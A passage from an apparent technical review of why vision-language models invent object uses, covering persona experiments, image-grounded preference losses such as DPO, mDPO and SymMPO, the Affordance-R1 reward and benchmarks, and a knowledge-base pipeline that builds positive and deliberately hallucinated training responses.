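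A revised version from September 2026 withdrew both interpretations. Of 3,213 usable responses from a Qwen model, 363 contained an empty list of objects, and 307 of these came from the chef prompt. The analysis had counted every comparison with an empty list as zero overlap. Removing these comparisons raised the average word overlap from 0.095 to 0.121, which is still low. The apparent cooking pattern came largely from the empty lists, which made up about two thirds of the chef data in that analysis. The original prompts had also asked different personas different questions.

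Farzulla then ran a better-controlled experiment with 48 new photographs and four personas: an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. Every persona had the same task, to name three visible objects and a plausible use for each. The experiment also varied the wording of the request and the random seed, to measure how much answers change when the persona stays the same. The table gives the average distance between answers.

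| Model | Different persona | Different wording | Different random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.341 |

Switching the persona changed Qwen's answers about as much as rewording the request did, and it changed LLaVA's answers less than rewording did. The answers depended on the photographs, since answers about different photographs were about 0.86 apart. These results cover only the photographs with a complete set of valid answers, 37 for Qwen and 32 for LLaVA.

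The study doesn't show that the models ignore the agent's body. The prompts allowed an ordinary use when no role-specific use was available, and most people could use a cup the same way whatever their job. Nobody checked whether the uses were feasible, so the study can't show whether personas make hallucinated affordances more or less common.

### From absent objects to invented functions

Most of the studies of model internals concern whether an object is present or whether an answer depends on the picture, so applying their findings to invented functions is an inference. To judge whether a steel spoon will attract a screw, a model must identify the spoon's properties and then work out what they make possible. Studies of absent objects can help explain errors in identifying properties, but they don't test how a model reasons from properties to uses.

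Absent-object errors and hallucinated affordances may have different causes, although there is some reason to expect a common one. Knives often appear with forks, and keys often have teeth, so a model could add the fork or the teeth through the same kind of association. But when Liu and colleagues weakened the components behind absent-object errors, errors about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models, while errors about attributes fell by only 17 and 23 percent in two models and didn't improve in the others. They suggest that imprecise visual features may cause attribute errors. Hallucinated affordances often depend on attributes such as sharpness or magnetism, so the components that lead a model to invent a fork may have little to do with why it invents a serrated edge. There is even less reason to infer a common cause for affordance mismatch, where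 the model may describe the part correctly and still be wrong about what it can do.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test all four explanations with pairs of real objects that differ in one functional part, such as a serrated key and a smooth one. They would physically try each proposed use and photograph the objects clearly enough for people to see the difference. They would ask a model about both the part and the use, with the photograph, without it, and with an accurate written description added. They would train probes to detect the part from activations in the vision encoder and later layers, then swap the relevant activations between the two photographs. They should train the probes on other kinds of object, so that the probes can't succeed by recognizing keys.

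| Main cause of the error | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Language prior | The model suggests the same use for both keys and when it has no photograph. It makes fewer errors when a close-up of the edge hides what the object is. |
| Weak visual features | Probes can't distinguish the keys even in the vision encoder. A sharper picture or a written description corrects the answer. |
| Information does not reach the answer | Probes distinguish the keys in the encoder and later layers, but the answer is the same for both. Swapping the activations has little effect at normal strength and changes the answer when researchers amplify them. |
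| Lack of physical experience | The model describes the edge correctly but is wrong about what it can cut, even with the written description. Training on the results of physical trials helps more than training on ordinary text about keys. |

A strong language prior could keep visual information from reaching the answer, so a model might show both patterns. The close-up is useful because it weakens the association with "key" while leaving the edge visible. As a simpler first step, Farzulla proposes asking about the same object each time and having people judge whether the suggested uses would work.

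The role of physical experience would be the hardest to test. A model can learn the results of trials only as text, images or recordings of movement, so its experience would be hard to separate from a written report that a smooth key failed to cut tape. If such reports were enough to correct the errors, the model would have lacked information that people rarely write down, and it wouldn't need a body to learn it.

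## Training objectives that tie an answer to the image

A model that has the right visual information but doesn't use it might learn to do so with further training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Training leads a model to use the image only if the loss stays high when the model ignores it. The most common losses don't guarantee this.

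### Imitation and preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For a picture *v*, a question *q* and an example response made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid v,q,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

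The model can raise these probabilities without getting better at reading pictures. Suppose an example response mentions the rubber pads on a shower rod, but the picture is too small to show them. The easiest way to lower the loss is to make the model more likely to mention rubber pads whenever it describes a shower rod. The model may then describe pads on a rod that has lost them. SFT also never shows the model a wrong answer to avoid.

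Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text-only models, trains on pairs of responses to the same question. One response is better than the other, and training makes it more likely relative to the worse one. With a picture added, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid v,q)}\right).$$

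- *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- β controls how far the model can drift from the reference model. Most of the studies below set it to 0.1.
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The expression inside the large brackets is the margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log probability of the preferred response by 4 nats (units of natural logarithm) and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the preferred response becomes about 55 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 400 times less likely. The margin is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.0, and the loss falls to −log σ(1.0) = −log 0.731,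 or 0.313.

The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred response lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 12, the margin would also be 1.0, even though the model had become less likely to give the preferred response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed in *mDPO* that preferred responses often do become less likely during DPO.

### How the loss can fall without the picture

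The log probability of a response is what the model would assign from the question alone plus what the picture adds. The second part is Zhao and colleagues' measure of the picture's influence, summed over the tokens. The margin is therefore β(*T* + *V*), where *T* is the change in how strongly the model prefers *y*_w to *y*_l without a picture, and *V* is the change in what the picture adds to that preference. In the worked example, *T* + *V* was 10 nats. If all 10 came from *T*, the loss would still be 0.313, but the picture would have no more influence on the choice than before.

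A model can learn to favor the preferred responses without using the image whenever something in the text distinguishes them from the rejected ones. If the preferred responses are longer, more cautious or more likely to name a part, the model can learn that style. They may also be more plausible in general. A model doesn't need a photograph to learn that a steel teaspoon probably won't attract a screw. Learning this would reduce hallucinated affordances, but it can't help with an object that differs from others of its kind.

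A training example might pair a photograph of a smooth key with two responses. The preferred response says that the edge is smooth and won't cut tape, and the rejected one says that the key's teeth will. A model trained only on such examples can learn to call every key smooth. A second example can show a serrated key with the same two responses and the preference reversed. If the model then learns to favor one response regardless of the image, a margin of 1.0 on the first example becomes −1.0 on the second. The losses are 0.313 and 1.313, and their average of 0.813 is worse than with no training. The model can bring the average below its untrained value only by using the photographs.

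In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the log probabilities of accurate and hallucinated responses before and after ordinary DPO. The gap between them widened by 18.5 when the model had the picture and by 7.6 when it had only the question. So the model learned something about the pictures, but it also learned a sizable preference for one kind of response regardless of the picture.

### Training with the pictures removed

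Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the pictures and once without. They then tested both versions with pictures on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without pictures did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

The researchers call this unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns which response is better without regard to the picture. But ordinary DPO achieved little in this experiment. It raised the average score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 58 to 56 percent. MMHal-Bench has only 96 images, so that drop amounts to about two answers. The experiment shows that using the pictures in training added nothing measurable to a small gain, but it doesn't show that the trained model ignores pictures when it answers.

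### Comparing pictures instead of responses

The remedy in *mDPO* is a second loss that keeps the response fixed and changes the picture:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v_l,q)}\right).$$

Here *v*_w is the original picture and *v*_l is a random crop covering less than 20 percent of it. Both terms contain the same question and response, so they differ only in the image. A third loss, called an anchor, penalizes the model if the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

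| | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 |

Both additions helped Bunny, and the image comparison helped more. Removing the image comparison raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 27.0 to 40.3 percent, while removing the anchor raised it to 34.3 percent. Part of the overall improvement may come from descriptions that cover less, since on another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions mentioned 75.6 percent of the objects in the pictures before mDPO and 67.4 percent after.

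The scores for each type of question are more informative about affordances. On questions with a false premise about the picture, Bunny's score rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. A question about how to use the serrated edge of a smooth key has this kind of false premise. But on questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. If the eight categories are equally large, each has only 12 questions, so the fall could be due to chance. It is still a reason not to assume that a model trained to invent fewer objects will also invent fewer properties.

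The choice of the second picture matters too. When the researchers replaced the crop with an unrelated picture, 40.7 percent of descriptions contained a hallucination, not much better than with ordinary DPO. They suggest that unrelated pictures are too easy to tell apart. By the same reasoning, a model trained with a crop that leaves out most of a key learns that it needs to see the key, but probably not that it needs to check for teeth.

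To create closer comparisons, Xie, Li and colleagues used an image generator to edit pictures so that the original response no longer fit. They also changed the DPO objective to give more weight to the picture. On MMHal-Bench, 53 percent of answers contained a hallucination with their method, compared with 59 percent with ordinary DPO on the same data. With an existing set of human corrections instead, the shares were 56 and 60 percent, a difference of about four answers.

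The measurements suggest that the pairs mattered more than the new objective. On pairs that differed only in the picture, ordinary DPO widened the gap between the correct and incorrect picture by 9.4, and the new objective widened it by 11.0. On pairs that differed in the response, the new objective reduced the text-only change from 7.6 to 6.4. But the direct measure of the picture's contribution was almost the same, at 11.3 for DPO and 11.1 for the new objective.

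### An objection to these losses

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image comparison doesn't follow from the mathematics behind DPO. That derivation assumes each response has a reward,

$$r(v,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)}+\beta\log Z(v,q),$$

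and that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. *Z* is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can calculate in practice. Ordinary DPO doesn't need it, because both responses have the same picture and question, so the two *Z* terms cancel. With two different pictures they don't cancel, and the image-comparison losses simply leave them out. This is a valid objection to the derivation, but a loss can work well without following from a particular theory.

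Their alternative, SymMPO, resembles the example with two keys. It pairs each picture with a similar one from the dataset and obtains a good response for each. The model learns to prefer each response when it appears with its own picture and reject it when it appears with the other. The researchers trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with each of the three methods on the same 21,400 pictures and questions.

| | Before | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
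|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, correct answers (%) | 41.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER, correct answers (%) | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The methods that compare pictures did much better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, but ordinary DPO was clearly the best at avoiding invented objects in long descriptions, which contradicts the comparison in *mDPO*. Liu, Song and colleagues suspect that their training data is the cause. They had one model caption each picture and a text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the claims in each response by whether they agreed with the caption. The captions covered the main objects but often missed fine details, so the sorting introduced errors. This explanation is plausible, but all three methods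 used the same data, so it doesn't obviously explain why ordinary DPO suffered least. The missing details are also a problem for affordances, because a model that sees only the caption "a key on a table" can't tell which claim about the key's edge is true.

The anchor may account for some of the benefit credited to image comparisons. When the researchers removed the anchor from SymMPO, 59.4 percent of MMHal-Bench answers contained a hallucination, more than before training. When they kept the anchor but removed the comparison between matched pictures, 50.0 percent did.

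### Attending to the right place

A model can also attend to the right part of a picture and still misread it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, studied this with questions about text in photographs, where they knew the location of the answer. They measured the ratio of LLaVA 1.5's attention on the region with the answer to its attention on the rest of the picture, then calculated accuracy on questions where this ratio exceeded 14.

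| | Average attention ratio | Accuracy when the ratio exceeded 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 14.7 | 66.3 |
| with DPO on human corrections | 15.6 | 65.7 |
| with P²-DPO | 18.7 | 70.1 |

Ordinary DPO slightly increased attention to the right region without improving accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that people usually create preference pairs by correcting the text of a response, and that such pairs contain little information about what the model misread. In their method, the model writes both responses. It receives the image plus an enlargement of the region it attended to for the preferred response, and a copy with that region partly erased for the rejected one. A second set of pairs contrasts clean images with noisy ones, and an additional loss increases the enlarged region's influence on the preferred response.

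For a key, the enlargement could show whether the edge is smooth. But the method assumes that the model attends to the right region and can make out the edge once it is larger. If the model still detects teeth that aren't there, the preferred response will contain the same error, because nobody checks that response.

The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell from 34.9 to 32 percent, while the AMBER attribute score fell from 83.8 to 83.4. Ordinary DPO lowered the attribute score further, to 82.5. Much of the evidence for preference training comes from LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model with plenty of room for improvement, so current models would probably improve less than these papers report.

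The data matter as well as the loss. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, found that results depend largely on whether the training responses resemble what the model itself would write. Their method produced fewer hallucinations with 4,800 examples than an earlier one did with 16,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain this mathematically by arguing that a model learns nothing from a pair if the reference model considers the preferred response almost impossible. But at the start of training, the model being trained and the reference model give that response the same tiny probability, so the ratio in the loss is 1 and the pair has as much weight as any other. Familiar responses must help for another reason, perhaps because they leave fewer differences of style to learn. *DA-DPO* (2026) also warns that DPO with images tends to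 overfit when the preference data are imbalanced, and adjusts training for the difficulty of each example.

DPO has made a model rely less on pictures in some cases, which an average can hide. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B conflicting evidence in a picture and a text. Before DPO, the model strongly favored whichever came last. Training on 1,834 pairs slightly weakened its preference for the picture when the picture came last, but strengthened its preference for the text when the text came last. Overall, the model followed misleading pictures less often, but it did not learn to weigh the two kinds of evidence more evenly.

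### Correcting the steps of an explanation

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an early mistake, such as calling the shower rod rigid, can carry over into the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models gave less of their attention to the picture than the model they were built from. Their answers usually contained a hallucination when their reasoning did, and almost never when it didn't. The researchers treat this as evidence that errors in the reasoning cause errors in the answer. They probably do, but a difficult picture could also cause both.

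Their training method, C3PO, works as follows:

1. The model answers questions about pictures. A separate program removes the least informative 10 percent of the tokens in its reasoning, and SFT trains the model on the shortened version.
2. The stronger model Qwen3-VL receives the picture, the question and the true answer. It finds and corrects hallucinated statements in the original reasoning.
3. The corrected reasoning with the true answer becomes the preferred response. The model's original output becomes a rejected response.
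4. The model produces two more rejected responses. For one, the researchers cover random parts of the picture. For the other, they instruct the model to rely on its expectations and partly ignore the picture.
5. DPO trains the model on the reasoning alone and on the reasoning and answer together, with an anchor for the preferred response.

The researchers trained five models with about 7 billion parameters each. On 300 photographs, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell for all five models. The largest drop was from 40.7 to 35.3 percent. The smallest was from 36.7 to 35.0 percent, a difference of about five descriptions. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The gains were modest but more consistent than those of two older methods, which sometimes made the models worse.

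C3PO uses the covered picture from step 4 only to obtain a bad response, then scores all the responses with the original picture. Because its loss doesn't compare pictures, the model can still lower the loss by learning how Qwen3-VL's corrections differ in style from its own writing.

None of the tests covered what an object could be used for. The method suits that problem in principle, because correcting one step in an explanation, such as "the whole rod is rigid", is more precise than rejecting the whole answer. The corrector would need to detect the rubber pads, which a member of the Qwen3-VL family failed to find in the bathroom task. Giving the corrector the true answer should help, but it could also lead the corrector to write a justification that the picture doesn't support. Qian and colleagues apply DPO directly to object functions, using pairs derived from an affordance knowledge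 base.

### Training a model to mark the usable part

Another approach trains the model to point to the part it would use. *Affordance-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the coordinates of boxes and points in answer to questions such as where to hold a knife. A separate program, SAM 2, converts these into a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the part.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Their algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, eight in this case, and compares each reward *r*_i with the rest of the group:

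$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Answers with a positive *A*_i become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. As in DPO, a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The reward has the following terms:

| Term | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Format | The response has a section for thinking, one for rethinking and one for the answer |
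| Box overlap | The predicted and correct boxes have an overlap score above 0.5 |
| Distance | The coordinates of boxes and points differ from the correct ones by less than 10 |
| Number of boxes | The answer includes all the usable areas |
| Recognition | The name the model gives to the affordance has a similarity above 0.8 to the correct name |

The overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 10 units square and one is shifted 3 units to the right of the other, they share 70 square units and cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the model receives the reward. If the shift is 4 units, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the model receives no reward.

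The box and distance terms tie the answer to the image more firmly than ordinary DPO does. A model can't work out the handle's coordinates from the words "where would you hold this knife", so without the image it could do little better than guess near the middle. The other terms tie the answer to the image less firmly. The format term rewards a section of rethinking even if the model reconsiders nothing. The recognition term compares words using word2vec, an older method that gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts, so it can rate opposites such as "open" and "close" as quite similar. A model can also often infer the right word from the question alone.

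### Scores and overlap measures

The main scores average IoU over masks in two ways. If *I*_i and *U*_i are the intersection and union for picture *i*, then

$$\text{gIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i}{U_i},\qquad \text{cIoU}=\frac{\sum_i I_i}{\sum_i U_i}.$$

gIoU gives every picture equal weight, while cIoU gives more weight to large parts. Suppose a model marks 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels of a tabletop correctly, then misses a 100-pixel rubber pad and marks 100 pixels elsewhere. Its gIoU is 0.45, but its cIoU is 0.88. For small functional parts, gIoU is the better measure. P50 is the share of pictures with an IoU of at least 0.5, and P50–95 averages that share over stricter thresholds up to 0.95.

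Wang, Wang and colleagues trained and tested the model on ReasonAff, their own dataset, which covers 48 kinds of object and 30 affordances. They also tested it on two older datasets, UMD and AGD20K, without further training. They compared it with Seg-Zero and Vision Reasoner, which learned to mark objects in general through reinforcement learning.

| Model | ReasonAff, gIoU (%) | ReasonAff, P50 (%) | UMD, gIoU (%) | AGD20K, gIoU (%) |
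|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.2 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| AffordanceLLM | 48.5 | 42.1 | 43.1 | not reported |
| Seg-Zero | 59.3 | 61.3 | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| Vision Reasoner | 63.0 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 27.0 |
| Affordance-R1 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 49.9 | 31.8 |

Affordance-R1 did best on all of these measures, including on the unfamiliar datasets. But most of its gain over Qwen2.5-VL didn't depend on the new reward terms. Without the rethinking, recognition and box-number terms, its gIoU on ReasonAff was already 60.6 percent, and adding them one at a time raised it to 63.0, 65.3 and 67.4 percent. On AGD20K, where the correct answer is a heat map rather than a sharp outline, it scored worse than Vision Reasoner on one of the three heat-map measures.

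The wording of the training questions also affected accuracy. ReasonAff takes its images and masks from an earlier dataset, Instruct-Part, whose questions named the part directly. GPT-4o rewrote them to describe a purpose. Training on the rewritten questions instead of the originals raised gIoU on UMD from 44.4 to 49.9 percent. But some rewritten questions no longer match their masks. One original question asked for the part of a cutting board that can support things, and the rewritten one asked where to put one's hands to steady the board while slicing. The whole surface is a correct answer to the original question, but someone slicing should keep their hands near the edge.

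Supervised systems learn to mark parts by imitating labeled examples. AffordanceLLM adds a special token to the language model's vocabulary and uses that token's vector to locate the part. Afford-X, a much smaller model, marks the objects that suit a task. CoA-VLA applies a similar idea to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot motions. Before the robot moves, the model outputs which object to use, where to grip it, where to put it and what path to follow. As with SFT in general, these systems can learn to reject unsuitable objects only if their training examples include such objects.

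### Benchmarks where every question has an answer

A mug with a broken-off handle can test whether a model will decline an unsupported use. Asked to mark the handle, the model should mark nothing. The datasets behind Affordance-R1's scores don't appear to include such cases:

| Dataset | What a test item contains | Pictures with no usable part |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonAff | A question written for an existing mask of the usable part | None, because every question starts from a mask |
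| AGD20K | An object paired with an affordance | None apparent, because the pairs describe uses the objects have |
| UMD | A picture of a tool with labels for its functional parts | None described |

A high score on these datasets shows that a model can find a usable part when there is one, but it does not measure whether the model would notice that the part is missing, blocked or unsuitable. Affordance-R1's P50 on ReasonAff is 74.5 percent. If half the pictures had no usable part and the model still marked something in all of them, its success rate would be about 37 percent.

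The reward has the same gap, because its box and distance terms compare the model's answer with a correct region and so, as described, can't reward an empty answer. Training may therefore teach the model that there is always something to mark. The model could then describe the broken mug accurately in its thinking section and still put a box around where the handle used to be.

Researchers could fix this by photographing the same objects with the relevant part present, missing and blocked, and by rewarding an empty answer when it is correct. They would need to mix all three cases so that a model couldn't score well by always giving an empty answer. They would also need to report false positives and false negatives separately.

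## Building training data from an affordance knowledge base

Building a preference pair requires knowing which of two responses is better. This is hard to judge from a photograph, which doesn't show how stiff a panel is or whether an edge will scratch. Qian and colleagues therefore start from an entry in the affordance knowledge base, which gives them an answer and a reason for it before they write the task or generate any pictures.

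### From a known use to a problem

Each task begins with a gold solution

$$g=(e^*,p^*,f^*),$$

where *e*\* is an object, *p*\* is one of its parts, and *f*\* is a use that the part's recorded attributes support. As an invented example, suppose the knowledge base lists scraping off soft residue as a use for the front edge of a plastic dustpan, because the edge is thin, firm and unlikely to scratch.

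The researchers give GPT-5.4 the gold solution and the attributes behind it, and ask it to write an everyday problem that needs this use. The problem must not name or hint at the object or part, and it may include only constraints that matter for the use. For the dustpan, the problem might be to remove dried candle wax from a varnished table without scratching the varnish. The constraint against scratching comes from the attributes of the plastic edge and rules out a metal edge.

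The researchers then add distractors. Any distractor with a part that has a similar use must fail for a specific reason, such as a weaker mechanism or a safety risk. A steel spatula would lift the wax but could scratch the varnish, and a sponge is too soft to lift it. A plastic ruler would do the job as well as the dustpan, so the researchers would have to leave it out.

Human annotators check each gold solution against the attributes in the knowledge base, so if an attribute is wrong, they can accept a wrong solution into the training data as correct.

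This process produced 868 training tasks, with 1,498 entities and 10,080 parts. According to the paper, none of their scenes, entities or parts appear in the 333 test tasks. However, the knowledge base counts a wet towel and a dry towel as two entities, so the training set could contain one and the test set the other. An appendix describes the two sets as separate "at the task and visual-instance level", which would allow this.

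### The exploration stack

A correct answer doesn't show a model how to search a room, so the researchers turn each task into a trajectory, a sequence of inspections that ends with the answer. They plan it with a stack, a list in which the top item always comes off first. The knowledge base provides a function *J*(*e*, *p*), which equals 1 if part *p* of object *e* has a use similar or relevant to the gold use, and 0 otherwise. The procedure has four steps:

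1. GPT-5.4 looks at the room and lists the objects to inspect, with up to three promising ones first. These form the stack.
2. If the top item is an object, the next action is to inspect it. The object comes off the stack, and its parts with *J* = 1 go on top.
3. If the top item is a part, the next action is to inspect it. The part comes off the stack and gets a yes or no verdict on whether its attributes meet the needs of the task.
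4. When the stack is empty, GPT-5.4 compares the parts that got a yes and answers with the gold part.

The table traces the wax task with two objects. The spatula has a blade and a handle. For simplicity, the dustpan has only a front edge.

| Turn | What the model sees | Verdict | Stack, top item first | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The room | | Spatula, dustpan | Inspect the spatula |
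| 2 | The spatula and its part names | | Blade, dustpan | Inspect the blade |
| 3 | The blade | No | Dustpan | Inspect the dustpan |
| 4 | The dustpan and its part name | | Front edge | Inspect the front edge |
| 5 | The front edge | Yes | Empty | Finish exploring |
| 6 | The list of parts with a yes | | Empty | Answer with the front edge |

The handle never goes on the stack because the knowledge base lists no relevant use for it. At turn 2, the prompt specifies whether each part can serve the purpose and why, and GPT-5.4 rephrases this. The training data would therefore rule out a wooden handle even if it could push the wax off, so a gap in the knowledge base can train the model to reject a use that works.

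The verdicts are also lenient. The published prompt fixes only the verdict for the gold part, which must be yes, although the paper describes the verdicts as fixed by the knowledge base, the stack and the gold solution. GPT-5.4 decides the other verdicts. Its instructions are to accept any physically plausible way of helping, even an indirect one, and to say no only if a part is clearly unsuitable, unsafe or not realistically useful. GPT-5.4 might say yes to the spatula's blade, for example, and mention the risk of scratches only in the final comparison. This keeps plausible candidates available for that comparison, but some of the training responses may approve poor matches.

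A trajectory continues until the stack is empty, even if the gold part was the first one inspected. These examples therefore train the model to search thoroughly, but not to recognize when it has enough evidence to stop.

### Three responses to the same view

At every turn, GPT-5.4 writes three responses, each from different instructions and information. Each response contains some reasoning and usually an action.

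GPT-5.4 writes the positive response using hidden guidance. At the start, it receives the use that the task needs and the attributes that would make that use possible. When it inspects a part, it receives a detailed list of the part's attributes. At the end, it receives the gold solution, instructions for using it, and the reasons why the other candidates are worse. GPT-5.4 must write as if it had worked all this out from the task and the pictures.

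For the normal negative, GPT-5.4 receives only the input a model would get in the test. It is not told to make mistakes, so any errors it makes are unprompted.

For the hard negative, GPT-5.4 must write fluently but make claims that the evidence doesn't support. The prompt replaces the positive prompt's description of the part with an instruction to "please hallucinate and speculate freely". If the part is the gold one, GPT-5.4 must make it sound less suitable than it is and, at the end, choose a different part if it can. The paper describes this response as written without grounding information from the knowledge base, but the published prompts include the intended use, the reference verdicts on each part and the name of the gold solution so that GPT-5.4 can avoid them.

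The following triple is an invented example for turn 3, when the model has just received a close-up of the spatula's blade and a description of it as stiff, uncoated steel.

| Response | Reasoning | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The blade is thin and stiff enough to get under the wax, but its bare steel edge could scratch the varnish. It isn't suitable. | Inspect the dustpan |
| Normal negative | The blade is thin and stiff, so it will slide under the wax. Holding it nearly flat should protect the table. | Answer with the blade |
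| Hard negative | The blade has a soft rubber coating along its edge, so it will lift the wax without marking the varnish. It is suitable. | Inspect the dustpan |

The normal negative has an affordance mismatch: it describes the blade correctly but underestimates the risk of scratches. The hard negative has a hallucinated affordance, because it relies on a coating that the blade doesn't have. Its next action matches the positive response's because both prompts name the next item on the stack. The two responses differ at this turn only in what they claim about the part, which makes them a good pair for teaching a model not to invent attributes. The actions can also differ at other turns. For example, after inspecting an object, the hard negative should choose a part without a relevant use.

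Only the positive response affects the stack and the later turns, so a mistake in a rejected response doesn't spoil the rest of the trajectory.

A normal negative may not be worse than the positive response. GPT-5.4 has the earlier positive turns in its context when it writes the negative, and it may well produce a sensible next step. DPO would still train the model to prefer the positive response, and the paper describes no check that the rejected response is worse.

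Hard negatives are more reliably wrong, but a model may be able to recognize them without using the image. For positives, GPT-5.4 is prompted to cover every object and part and to give detailed instructions for use. For hard negatives, it is prompted to skip some objects and parts and keep the instructions vague. A model could lower the DPO loss just by learning this difference in style.

The knowledge base could help with this because it contains variants of the same object with different attributes. Researchers could reverse the preference when a blade is coated instead of bare, as with the smooth and serrated keys. They would also have to leave the coating out of the written description to make the model rely on the picture.

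A study of simpler hard negatives also suggests caution. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three models on questions whose wrong answers were close to the right one. All three improved at spatial questions on a separate benchmark, but the improvement carried over little to other kinds of question. Part–whole questions, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man, barely tested vision, since six models answered 66 to 95 percent of them correctly when a plain gray image replaced the photograph.

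### What SFT and DPO receive

The SFT data consist of 19,533 examples from the positive trajectories, or about 22 per task, so each example is probably a single turn. The model receives the conversation up to that turn and learns to write the next positive response.

The DPO data consist of 5,000 pairs, each with a positive response and a rejected one from the same turn. The researchers tried normal negatives and hard negatives in separate training runs. They also trained models with SFT and then DPO on hard negatives.

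They removed the hidden guidance from the DPO context, so it contains the task, the current view and the conversation so far, as in the test. (They do not say clearly whether they also removed it for SFT.) But GPT-5.4 still had the guidance when it wrote the preferred response. If that response mentions an attribute that neither the shrunken picture nor the short description shows, the model learns to prefer a claim it has no evidence for.

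The earlier turns in the conversation also come from positive responses, so each decision in training follows a well-guided search. In the test, the model has to continue from its own search, including any mistakes.

The researchers trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on four GPUs. The batch sizes and numbers of updates below follow from the settings they report.

| | SFT | DPO |
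|---|---|---|
| Training data | 19,533 responses | 5,000 pairs |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 3 |
| Examples per update | 128 | 64 |
| Updates, approximately | 460 | 230 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both stages used low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original parameters fixed and train a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's matrices of parameters, then apart from a scaling factor the new matrix is

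$$W' = W + BA.$$

The researchers used rank 4, so *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

They left the image encoder unchanged, so training could teach the language model to use the visual features better, but it could not add detail the encoder had missed.

### Why SFT alone doesn't penalize invented attributes

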